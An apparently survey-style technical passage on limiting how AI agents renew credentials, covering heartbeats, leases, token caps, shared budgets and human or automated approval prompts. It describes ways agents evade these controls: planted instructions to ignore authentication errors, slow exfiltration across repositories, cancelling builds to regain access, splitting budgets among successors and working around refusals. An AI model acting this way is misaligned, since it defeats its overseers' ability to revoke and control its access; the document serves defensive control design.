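Deochake tested the protocol on agents running GPT-4o-mini in a sandbox, with settings that gave a bound of 20 seconds. He killed the parent of five workers while they were making tool calls. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

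In another test, a worker was told to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only guardrails in its own software to stop it, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it still followed the instruction, but the services refused all ten of its attempts. In a third test, with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but this matters little because the services refuse the calls whatever the model outputs. The choice of comparison matters more. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement by comparing a 40-second window with one-hour credentials, but the improvement over five-minute credentials would be 7.5-fold. The remaining 40 seconds could still allow harm, since they would be enough for about 160 calls at the rate of the five workers.

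#### What a heartbeat shows

Suppose the agent in the running example is a sub-agent with heartbeat-bound write access. If someone stops its parent at 09:20, the access ends by 09:20:40 and the status check at 09:22 fails. If nobody stops the parent, it sends another 8,520 heartbeats by 09:00 the next morning, and the access stays open throughout. Waiting for the build result is an ordinary reason for the parent to keep running.

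A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running, not whether the sub-agent's work is legitimate or finished. Deochake says that the protocol does not detect misbehaviour and relies on other monitoring for that. The total exposure is the time it takes somebody to notice a problem and stop the parent, plus the 40-second bound, which hardly matters if noticing takes all night. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats heartbeats as a way to limit how long a credential lasts once renewal stops.

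Deochake also lets a parent cut off a single sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. This is weaker than stopping the parent, because all the parent's sub-agents receive the same signed message, so an excluded sub-agent could get a copy from a sibling. In one of Deochake's delivery methods, the agents routinely forward heartbeats to one another.

The parent also cannot easily withdraw only part of a sub-agent's access. A heartbeat renews everything the credential allows, so ending write access at 09:20 while the status checks continue would require separate credentials, each with its own heartbeat key.

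### When the parent is also an agent

The parents in Deochake's protocol are also agents, so the reasons for distrusting a sub-agent's calls apply to them too. A planted instruction may have reached both. Even an honest parent may know only what its sub-agent has reported. If the sub-agent reports that it is still waiting for the build, the parent has a legitimate reason to keep running, and its heartbeats then renew the sub-agent's access based on the sub-agent's own report.

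Adding a grandparent to supervise the parent moves the problem up a level. In Deochake's protocol, the chain ends at a root authority, which the security analysis assumes nobody can compromise. The guarantee for the whole tree depends on that assumption and on somebody telling the root when to stop renewing.

In some systems, the component at the top is itself an agent. *HearthNet* (2026) describes a smart home run by agents, where a root agent oversees the others and authorises them through leases. If an agent restarts after a crash and presents an expired lease, the root agent rejects the lease, and the restarted agent has to fetch the current state of the home and request a new authorisation. This protects the home from an agent that acts on old information, but not from a root agent that grants a lease it should have refused.

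Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, judge whether a witness is independent by who ultimately controls it. They study agents that rewrite their own code and propose successors, which need approval before they can act. A proposed successor could present several approvers that have different names but answer to the same authority it does. Zhu and Wang therefore ignore names and process numbers and count only approvers that a different authority controls. By that standard, a parent under the same authority as its sub-agent cannot vouch for it independently, however many levels lie between them.

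The standard needs an accurate record of who controls whom, and Zhu and Wang's prototype takes that record from a fixed table that somebody has to fill in. The standard also covers only control, not influence. A parent under a completely separate authority may still believe whatever the sub-agent tells it, which is why the test in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* covers what the agent can bring about as well as who signs the evidence.

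The regress has to end at something that is not an agent, such as a person, a clock, or a program that applies a fixed rule to a measurement.

### Leases that depend on the machine

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system of that last kind, called Enclawed. It is meant for supercomputers, where one command from an agent can start processes on many machines. Each machine has a small hardware device that holds a signing key and reports whether anyone has tampered with it. The key never leaves the device, so software on the machine cannot forge the device's signature.

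Every second, a supervisor program running alongside each process sends a heartbeat that the device has signed. If the heartbeat is new and reports a clean device, a group of coordinators grants a lease, which lasted ten seconds in Metere's tests. Heartbeats are numbered in increasing order and each can obtain only one lease, so an attacker can't get another by replaying an old heartbeat. The supervisor pauses the process if the lease lapses and resumes it when a new lease arrives. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process and the coordinators expel it.

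Gray and Cheriton pointed out that a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. Metere also addresses this danger. In Enclawed, the holder counts the term from when it sent the heartbeat, not from when the lease arrived, and subtracts a safety margin, so it stops before the lease expires on the coordinators.

When Metere removed the real device during a 16-process job, the supervisors killed every process, the first after 293 milliseconds. In another test, all 16 agents running on the open model Gemma 4 paused when too few coordinators remained to approve leases. Metere ran the tests on a single computer, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it behaves across a real cluster.

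A clean device shows only that nobody has tampered with it. Metere writes, "Leases bound who may act, not what they compute". In the running example, the machine stays clean all night, so the coordinators would keep renewing the lease and the agent would still have write access in the morning. The malicious error message at 03:00 would not stop the renewals, because it deceives the model without altering the device.

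### Leases that depend on the agent and its task

An issuer can also make renewal depend on how the agent behaves. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built AEGIS, a system for shared scientific computers. Each agent receives a profile, based on its task, that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may move. A monitor watches the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed record to a central verifier every second. AEGIS slows the agent's job for a minor violation, withdraws file access or suspends the job for a more serious one, and ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials for the most serious.

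AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues implemented and raised no false alarms on the normal workflows they tried. The profiles alone detected 75% of the attacks, and catching the rest required a list of known attack patterns.

The agent cannot alter the record, but it chooses the behaviour that is recorded, so it can keep its access by staying within its profile. The agent in the running example would pass every check, because reading the build's status is allowed. If the message at 03:00 told it to copy another project's files, AEGIS should detect the violation within seconds, but the profile would permit the agent to change code in its own repository if the message told it to.

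*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes state-bound authorisation, which checks instead whether the agent and its circumstances still match what the user approved. If either changes in a way the grant does not allow, a monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action would be harmless. Text from an untrusted web page can count as such a change once it enters the agent's lasting memory.

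A change in the phase of the task can also suspend a grant. When a coding agent moves from testing its work to publishing it, it needs different permissions, although its model, tools and memory are the same. In the running example, the task moves from editing to waiting at 09:20. A grant limited to the editing phase would end then, as long as the workflow software rather than the agent reports the change. A check on the agent alone would let the grant continue all night, because the agent itself does not change. The paper is a formal proposal, and it leaves open how often such checks would interrupt legitimate work.

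A permission can also become unjustified because the agent's surroundings change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) links each permission to the evidence that justifies it and the conditions under which that evidence applies. For example, an operator may let an agent trade on its own because it performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, those tests no longer support the permission. The system can then lower the agent's trading limits or require a person's approval, and restore the permission when the evidence applies again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

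This approach could work well in the running example. The operator would record that write access is justified only while no build is pending. When the build system reported at 09:20 that the build had joined the queue, the issuer would restrict the agent to read-only access. If the build failed the next morning, the same system would report it, and the agent would regain write access in time to repair the code.

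But the operator has to think of that condition in advance, and the agent must not be able to change the state of the queue. If the agent had permission to cancel builds, it could cancel this one and get its write access back.

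## Limits on how long and how often access can be renewed

An issuer can also let an agent renew its own access but limit how long or how often it can do so. The agent can then keep a grant while it works, or while it polls a stuck build, but only until it reaches the limit. The issuer doesn't need an outside signal that the work is finished. But someone has to set the limit in advance, and it has to cover every way the agent can regain access, including applying for a new grant.

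### A final renewal time

Kerberos, a login system used on many company networks, has a limit of this kind. A person or program logs in to a central server and receives a ticket to present to other services. A renewable ticket has two expiry times (Neuman, *Kerberos V5*, 2005). The first is when the current copy expires. If the holder renews the ticket before then, the server issues a new copy with a later expiry. The second is the latest expiry any copy may have, and renewal doesn't change it. Microsoft describes this second time as a limit on the cumulative lifetime of all the copies.

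If the server first issues the ticket at *t*₀, each copy lasts *d*, the latest renewal happens at *v*, and the final time is *R* after first issue, the access ends at

min(*v* + *d*, *t*₀ + *R*)

In its guidance for Windows Server 2008, Microsoft advises setting *R* to seven days.

The short life of each copy of a ticket limits the damage from theft. At each renewal, the server can check a list of stolen tickets and refuse to extend any on it, so a thief may lose access within hours instead of keeping it until the ticket's final expiry time.

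In the running example, suppose the issuer gives the agent ten-minute write access, renewable until 10:00. The agent keeps renewing while it edits and while it polls. At 10:00 its write access ends, 40 minutes after it stopped needing it, even though the build is still in the queue. A plain one-hour deadline would have ended this agent's access at the same time. The renewable version is better for an agent that crashes or stops renewing at 09:20, because its access lapses within ten minutes.

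### Vault tokens with and without an end

Vault, a HashiCorp program, stores passwords and keys and issues tokens for access to them. HashiCorp's *Tokens* describes both capped and uncapped renewal in Vault. The holder of an ordinary token can renew it up to a maximum age, which is 32 days unless an administrator changes it. Vault recalculates this maximum at every renewal, so an administrator can shorten it while the token is in use. An administrator can also set an explicit maximum on a token, which no later setting can extend.

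A periodic token in Vault has no maximum age by default. Each renewal resets its remaining lifetime to the full period, so it never expires if the holder always renews in time. HashiCorp intends periodic tokens for long-running services, such as one that keeps database connections open, and treats renewal as a sign that the system is still running. This is reasonable for a service that needs its database for as long as it runs. It would be a poor choice for the agent in the running example, unless an administrator added an explicit maximum of, say, one hour, after which Vault would revoke the token however recently the agent had renewed it.

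### The fresh-application loophole

A cap on a token doesn't limit an agent that can get another token. Vault blocks one way around the cap. When a holder uses its token to create more, Vault records the new tokens as children and revokes them along with the parent. HashiCorp says this prevents a user from escaping revocation by generating "a never-ending tree of child tokens".

But a client that logs in again by another method receives a token with no parent and a new lifetime. HashiCorp suggests doing this when a token can no longer be extended. According to *Vault Agent and Vault Proxy Auto-Auth*, HashiCorp's helper program Vault Agent (which is not an AI agent) automatically renews a token for as long as Vault allows and then tries to log in again. It also tries to log in again if somebody has revoked the token, so an operator who wants to cut off a program that uses Vault Agent has to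 disable the program's login as well as revoke its token.

Apache Spark, a system for processing data on many machines, can run jobs for longer than the maximum lifetime of the tokens they need. If the operator gives Spark a keytab, a file containing its long-term Kerberos key, Spark can obtain new tokens "indefinitely", according to its documentation. If Spark has only a renewable ticket, it can renew the ticket until the final time, and then somebody has to obtain a new one. The cap therefore works as intended only if Spark has no keytab. One reason to have renewable tickets, according to Neuman, is that a client that kept fetching new short-lived tickets would need long-term access to its secret key, which is a greater risk than holding a long-lived ticket.

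An operator can keep the login secret away from the agent, so the agent must ask the issuer for every grant. But the issuer could still approve 24 one-hour grants in a row. To enforce a one-hour cap on total access, the issuer must record how much access it has already given and to whom.

### Caps that follow the lineage

The record has to cover an agent's sub-agents and successors, since they can apply for access as easily as the agent itself. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, requires that a sub-agent's grant end no later than its parent's and that its budget not exceed what the parent has left. If a parent has several sub-agents at once, their combined budgets may not exceed that remainder.

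*Bounded Agents* (2026) places six such ceilings on a chain of delegation, including caps on its depth, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost. The infrastructure sets them when a session starts, and they can only fall as authority passes down the chain. But a session limit has the same loophole as a token limit if the agent can start new sessions.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a delegated permission likewise cannot outlast the parent's. A controller provides long-lived access through repeated short delegations, each of which appears in the audit record. An auditor could therefore see all 24 grants in the running example, but recording them doesn't prevent further grants.

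#### Successors and copies

Zhu and Wang show why a cap on each successor is not enough. An agent that may spend up to 100 units might produce two modified versions of itself. If each is acceptable alone, a rule that judges them separately gives each the original's grant, so together they can spend 200 units.

The proposed solution is a ledger outside the agents' control. What all generations have spent, plus what the live ones may still spend, can never exceed the original grant. If the first agent spends 30 of its 100 units and then splits in two, its successors share the remaining 70. Replacing an agent with an earlier version restores the old code but not the 30 units. A separate ceiling limits the total authority all agents can hold at once.

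A lineage can get a new allowance only through a grant from an independent authority. Zhu and Wang's prototype reached the expected decision in all 64 replays of their 32 test cases. This shows the code follows the rules in those cases, but it doesn't test the assumption that every action passes through the ledger.

Their budgets can measure any consumable quantity, so an issuer could use the same ledger to track minutes of write access. In the running example, the issuer could give the lineage 60 minutes in total. The agent could use them in one stretch or divide them among sub-agents, but a sub-agent that appeared at 10:00 would have none left.

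#### Keeping one count

The members of a lineage have to share a single count, and ordinary software often gets this wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 110 cases in which agents overspent their operators' money or frameworks had no way to prevent it, 11 of which involved delegation to several sub-agents. Two sub-agents may both read the remaining budget before either deducts its own spending, so each makes its next call as if the other had spent nothing. In Khan's test, a program with this flaw went over its limit in all 30 runs, while one with a locked counter never did. The catalogue comes from public bug reports chosen because they concerned budgets, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

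In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated purchasing agents with no shared count of their total exposure. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated a total exposure of $250,000 a day. When a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With a thousand agents, it averaged 48 times the limit. A shared ledger that charged each order before it went through kept every run within the limit, but it was much less reliable when its charges were wrong.

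### Elastic least privilege

The most detailed proposal for limiting renewal is elastic least privilege, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa published in October 2026. An agent starts with a small set of permissions that it can hold without drawing on a budget. It can lease more within limits its owner sets, but each leased permission draws on the budget for every minute the agent holds it, even when unused. In the running example, the status checks would therefore not extend the lease, and the permission would draw on the budget at the same rate between checks as during them.

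#### Earlier budgets for people

Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to proposals for human employees. In 2004 JASON, a group that advises the US government, suggested measuring access to secrets in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance open one electronic document for one day. Later designs let employees buy tokens in a market, or gave them a budget for each period and charged more for powerful roles.

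One such system's designers worried that budgeting would burden users, and that people would spend whatever was left before the period ended. An agent's planner, which chooses its actions, can compare how much of the budget each action would use at every step without tiring, and refilling the budget continuously removes the end-of-period deadline. But employees were expected to save their budgets because running out could lead to an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, so Parkinson and colleagues make the issuer enforce the budget.

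#### How the price works

Each permission has a power, *w*, which depends on what the permission lets the agent change. In the sample settings, *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The longest lease is 60/*w* minutes, so the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20 before it has to renew.

The cost per minute of everything the agent holds above its baseline is

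*ρ* = *s* × Σ *h* × *w*

where the sum covers all the extra grants. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties, here the three in Meta's Rule of Two. A session with one of the three has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The issuer refuses the third whatever the budget.

The multiplier applies to every extra grant, so adding one permission can make another use more units per minute. Suppose an agent has read untrusted bug reports and then leases read access to a public repository's code for 1.5 units a minute. If it adds write access, which counts as a way to change state, the multiplier doubles from 1.5 to 3. The two permissions together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

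The factor *h* is a surcharge for repeated requests. For a grant made at time *t*, it is

*h* = 1 + *λ* × Σ 2^(−(*t* − *t*ⱼ)/*T*)

where the *t*ⱼ are the times of the lineage's earlier requests, including refused ones. The sample settings are *λ* = 0.25 and *T* = 30 minutes. A request made moments ago therefore adds 25% to the basic price, one made half an hour ago adds 12.5%, and one made an hour ago adds 6.25%. The surcharge stays fixed for the length of the lease.

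The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget, without refills, could cover ten minutes of all the permissions the agent would then hold. If the budget falls to zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, and the surcharge depends on the number of requests across the whole lineage, so creating a sub-agent neither adds to the budget nor resets the request count.

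#### What the planner sees

The planner can see the cost of each candidate tool and of the permissions it holds but isn't using, and it can return a permission early. In one of Parkinson and colleagues' examples, an agent fixing a failing build reads the code for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 if the agent had requested both at the start and kept them for a full 20-minute lease.

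The example shows how the prices work but isn't evidence that agents would respond to them. Parkinson and colleagues generated it with a short simulation, chose settings that made the behaviour visible, and say it is not an empirical result. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents would respond. It tested whether five leading agents could estimate how much of a budget they still needed and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Agents' performance on the tasks correlated only weakly with their awareness of the budget (about 0.35), although training could improve that awareness. Those budgets covered computation and the cost of actions, and agents might handle privilege differently.

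The limits don't depend on the planner's cooperation. An agent that ignores the prices simply runs out sooner.

### The running example with a budget

Suppose the repository in the running example is public and the agent has read its bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Writing adds a second property, so the multiplier is 3. Write access alone uses 3 × 3 = 9 units of the budget a minute. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so it falls by 4 each minute.

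The agent leases write access at 09:00 with a full budget. It finishes its changes at 09:20, as the first lease ends, but renews to keep checking the build through the same grant. The table shows the budget at each renewal and the amount the issuer requires to accept the renewal, assuming each new lease starts as the old one ends.

| Time | Budget without the surcharge | Required | Budget with the surcharge | Required |
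|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 600 | 90 | 600 | 90 |
| 09:20 | 520 | 90 | 520 | 104 |
| 09:40 | 440 | 90 | 412 | 113 |
| 10:00 | 360 | 90 | 285 | 119 |
| 10:20 | 280 | 90 | 148 | 122 |
| 10:40 | 200 | 90 | 3 (refused) | 125 |
| 11:00 | 120 | 90 | | |
| 11:20 | 40 (refused) | 90 | | |

The issuer first refuses after 140 minutes without the surcharge and after 100 minutes with it. In both cases it passes the request to the owner. If the owner does nothing, the agent loses write access, whereas an idle timer would have let it write until morning.

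#### After the refusal

The agent can regain access after the refusal, because the budget starts to refill as soon as the agent holds no extra permissions. Suppose the owner never answers and the issuer decides each new request by the budget alone. Without the surcharge, the budget reaches 90 again at 11:30, and the agent can have another 20-minute lease. After each lease, it waits 16 minutes for the next. By 09:00 the next morning, it has held write access for more than 14 of the 24 hours.

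The surcharge restricts an agent caught in a loop much more than one that waits between requests. In the sample settings, a request to the owner lapses after 30 minutes. If the agent asks again only at that point, it gets 20 minutes of write access followed by 30 without, at least for the first few hours. If it repeats the request every two minutes, as it does with its status checks, the surcharge rises until write access uses nearly six times the basic amount of budget. The budget then takes about an hour and three-quarters to cover the next lease and runs out about 11 minutes into it.

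### Grants that cost less than the refill

With the same settings, read access to the public repository's code uses only 1.5 units a minute. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so it never falls, and the agent can renew the permission every hour indefinitely. Renewing that often adds only about 8% to the units used. Even read access to a private repository uses just 3 units a minute, because power measures what a permission can change, not how confidential the data is. The data's sensitivity affects the number of units used only through the multiplier.

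Write access would also stay below the refill rate if the agent had not read any untrusted text, because the multiplier would be 1.5 and the access would use 4.5 units a minute. Only the surcharge would then end the access, at about 16:40.

Parkinson and colleagues guarantee a bound on total exposure, which they measure by adding up the power of the agent's extra permissions over time. Between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *e* as the total power the agent holds above its baseline,

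∫ *e* d*t* ≤ budget at *t*₁ + 5 × (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + any extra credit the owner approves

Over 24 hours, starting with a full budget and no extra credit, this comes to 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800. Continuous write access for 24 hours uses only 3 × 1,440 = 4,320, so the guarantee would have allowed the agent to write all night. In the running example, write access runs out because of the multiplier. The bound also keeps growing as long as the agent runs. A refilling budget limits the rate of exposure, but by itself it never ends a grant that uses the budget more slowly than it refills.

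#### Taking a little at a time

In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, a malicious instruction leads an agent to request access to one private repository after another, once a minute. The price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository, and the agent's budget can't cover the ninth. The budget runs out soon afterwards, by which time the agent has had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes.

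A more patient attacker would do better, because the budget is used up by time and copying a file may take seconds. Suppose the agent requests access to a private repository every five minutes and gives it up after one. By the same formulas, each request would end up using about 9 units while the budget gained 25. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in the example in four hours without needing the owner's approval, though the Rule of Two would still stop it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits exposure and not harm. For permissions whose misuse nobody can undo, they recommend either forbidding them or requiring approval for each use.

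Mohammadi found a similar weakness in budgets that reset after a fixed period. An attacker who spread a campaign over three periods got 72% of it through. A single budget for all three periods either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

A fixed total may suit a single task better, since an operator can more easily estimate how long one build fix should take than how much access an agent will need over a month. The issuer could then combine the budget with a final renewal time for the lineage. The budget would discourage the agent from holding powerful permissions during the task, and the final renewal time would end all permissions, even those that use little of the budget. If that time were 10:00, the agent in the running example would lose write access 40 minutes earlier than under the budget alone.

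### Arbitrary prices, drained budgets and blocked work

Parkinson and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, including that the weights assigned to permissions are arbitrary. They reply that the order of the weights need not be arbitrary, since platforms such as GitHub already rank permissions from least to most powerful, and that their guarantees hold for any positive weights. The guarantees do hold, but whether the agent can write until morning depends on whether write access uses 9 units a minute or 4.5.

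Setting the price too high is safer than setting it too low. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging half the correct price let total exposure exceed the limit in 32% of runs, with no warning from the ledger. Charging four times the correct price let through only 5% of the proposed purchases by value, a failure that the company would notice and could correct. Prices can also be wrong because losses are linked. When one event made many purchases harder to reverse at once, prices that were correct for separate purchases led to excessive exposure in 59% of runs.

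An attacker can also drain the budget to block legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues consider this an attack on availability, not a safety failure, and point out that an owner who finds the budget empty during an unrelated task can tell that something is wrong. The surcharge would also remain after the attack, because it counts requests across the lineage. For nearly an hour after the simulated attack emptied the budget, the user's next task could not have obtained write access without approval.

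Capping each workflow's share of the budget reduces this problem. When one workflow misbehaved in Mohammadi's simulation, an innocent workflow that shared its budget completed only 48% of its work. With each workflow limited to 60% of the total, the innocent workflow completed 89%. An attacker could still stop the workflow it controlled but had less effect on the others.

Even without an attacker, a small budget can make an agent useless, and a large one hardly restrains it. Parkinson and colleagues propose that when a request exceeds the agent's remaining credit, the issuer should pass it to the owner instead of refusing it. If the owner approves, the issuer adds enough credit to cover the approved leases, which the agent can spend only on those permissions during that task. Further requests join the one already waiting, so in the simulated attack the owner would have seen a single request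 for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to be summarising bug reports. In the running example, the owner would receive a request for write access at 10:40, 80 minutes after the agent's last change to the code.

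## Renewal by a person or an automated reviewer

Passing a renewal request to the agent's owner helps only if the owner notices when the agent no longer needs the access. That depends on what the request shows, who wrote it, how long the owner has to answer, and what the issuer does if the owner doesn't answer. The same factors matter when an automated reviewer, which is a second model, answers in the owner's place.

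### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a renewal request, the grant should lapse. The owner may be asleep or may never have received the message, and neither is evidence that the agent still needs access. If the issuer treated silence as consent, an attacker could also easily extend access by making the agent ask at night.

Suppose the running example uses one-hour leases, so the agent needs an approval at 10:00 and every hour after that. The owner approves every request until leaving work at 17:30. If the grant expires when the owner doesn't respond, the agent loses write access at 18:00, but if it renews by default, the agent can still write at 09:00 the next morning.

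People can be slow to reply to a renewal request, and if the lease lapses in the meantime, the agent may have to stop in the middle of useful work. An issuer can make this less likely by asking early, as hosts do under the Port Control Protocol. A request at 09:30 for a lease that ends at 10:00 gives the owner half an hour to reply.

A lapse also differs from a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the coding agent Codex reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. An agent can reasonably ask again after a lapse, once the owner is back, whereas a refusal should stand until something relevant changes.

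### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. By default, these prompts appeared before the agent ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or the period, and the figure does not separate harmless requests from risky ones. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

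Most approval prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful person would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the reviewer missed, and 110 got past both.

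About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and developers may take more care with their own projects.

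*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see them repeatedly. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from approval prompts to the agent's work.

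Time also limits how much attention a person can give to requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which agents would have stopped to ask a person about 720 of 10,000 actions. Answering those requests at 30 seconds each would take six hours.

### Eight prompts between 10:00 and 17:00

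With one-hour leases, the owner in the running example receives eight renewal requests between 10:00 and 17:00. If the owner approves each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the agent keeps its write access through all eight with probability *p*⁸. The table applies this formula to four of Anthropic's figures.

| What people approved | Approval rate | Chance that access survives eight prompts |
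|---|---|---|
| All permission prompts, August 2026 | 97% | 0.78 |
| All permission prompts, earlier figure | 93% | 0.56 |
| Dangerous commands in the experiment | 86.4% | 0.31 |
| Plans for a piece of work | 61% | 0.02 |

Anthropic did not measure the approval rate for unneeded renewals. The 93% covers every kind of prompt. An owner might refuse more often after learning that the agent had changed nothing for hours, or less often after approving the same request an hour earlier.

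The answers are also unlikely to be independent, because the same person gives all eight. If 93% of owners always approved and the rest always refused, access would survive with probability 0.93. With a mixture of more and less careful owners and the same average approval rate, the probability would be between 0.56 and 0.93.

The calculation assumes that a refusal is final. If the agent could ask once more after each refusal, and the owner approved the second request at the same rate, each renewal would succeed with probability 1 − 0.07² = 0.9951. The chance of obtaining all eight renewals would rise from 0.56 to 0.96. Allowing repeated requests therefore removes most of the protection, because the agent needs only one approval for each renewal.

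Agents sometimes look for ways around a refusal. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

### How one answer becomes a standing permission

Many approval prompts let the user skip later ones. Anthropic explains that when a Claude Code user approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves a rule that applies to all future sessions in that repository. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. If the agent in the running example wrote to the repository through a shell command, an owner who chose this option at 10:00 would never see the other seven requests, and the agent could still use the command the following month.

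The saved permission can also be much wider than the action that prompted it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5% and rules that allow an interpreter such as Python at another 43%. Interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

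Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision.

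*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission that suits today's task may not suit next week's, citing a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents. That review also found that users often have to choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on an automated review they cannot inspect.

An issuer could remember an answer temporarily. For example, "don't ask again" could apply only to the present task and end at the lineage's final renewal time. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which a person signs a mandate that lists the services and actions an agent may use and when the mandate expires. Routine actions need no further approval, but each high-risk action needs a fresh signature from the person's own device, valid only for that exact action. Ganesan has not yet built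 a full implementation.

### Permission settings in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both let users choose who reviews the agent's actions, but their defaults differ. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Codex relies more on a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox is usually limited to the current workspace, with network access off. The agent needs approval to exceed these limits, and OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer.

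| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default reviewer | A classifier, in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | The user |
| Actions that need no review | Read-only actions and most edits in the working directory | Routine actions inside the sandbox |
| Stricter choices | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network requests; `dontAsk` denies anything that would need a prompt | `untrusted` asks before any command outside a trusted set |
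| Looser choices | `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all prompts | `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox |
| How long approval lasts | One action, the rest of the session, or indefinitely through a saved rule | One retry of an action that the reviewer denied, or indefinitely through a saved rule |
| After repeated denials by the automated reviewer | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

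In both products, the lifetimes listed here depend on actions, sessions and saved rules. None is set in minutes, so a one-hour lease would need a new setting or an issuer outside the agent.

Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal in several cases. If the server that reviews actions returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. When it runs without a user present and nobody has set a mode, it denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it.

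### Fewer and better requests

#### Putting requests together

An owner who runs ten agents on hourly leases would receive 80 requests in the example's eight-hour working day. Combining requests that arrive together would reduce this to eight lists. When a budget runs out, Parkinson and colleagues' issuer similarly adds new requests to the one already waiting.

People may examine a larger proposal more carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The same users are therefore willing to say no when a prompt concerns something they care about. Many of the plan rejections may be about the design of the work rather than its safety, so the gap does not show that plan approval prevents harm.

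One bad request can go unnoticed in a batch of ten, so the owner needs to be able to refuse a single item. Approving a plan should also permit only what the plan contains. In Claude Code, the options for approving a plan set the permission mode for the work that follows, and one of them switches the session to automatic review.

#### Using the issuer's records

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the design of approval prompts in current products and found that most show a raw command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Adding the agent's explanation does not solve this, because the agent may be mistaken or following a planted instruction.

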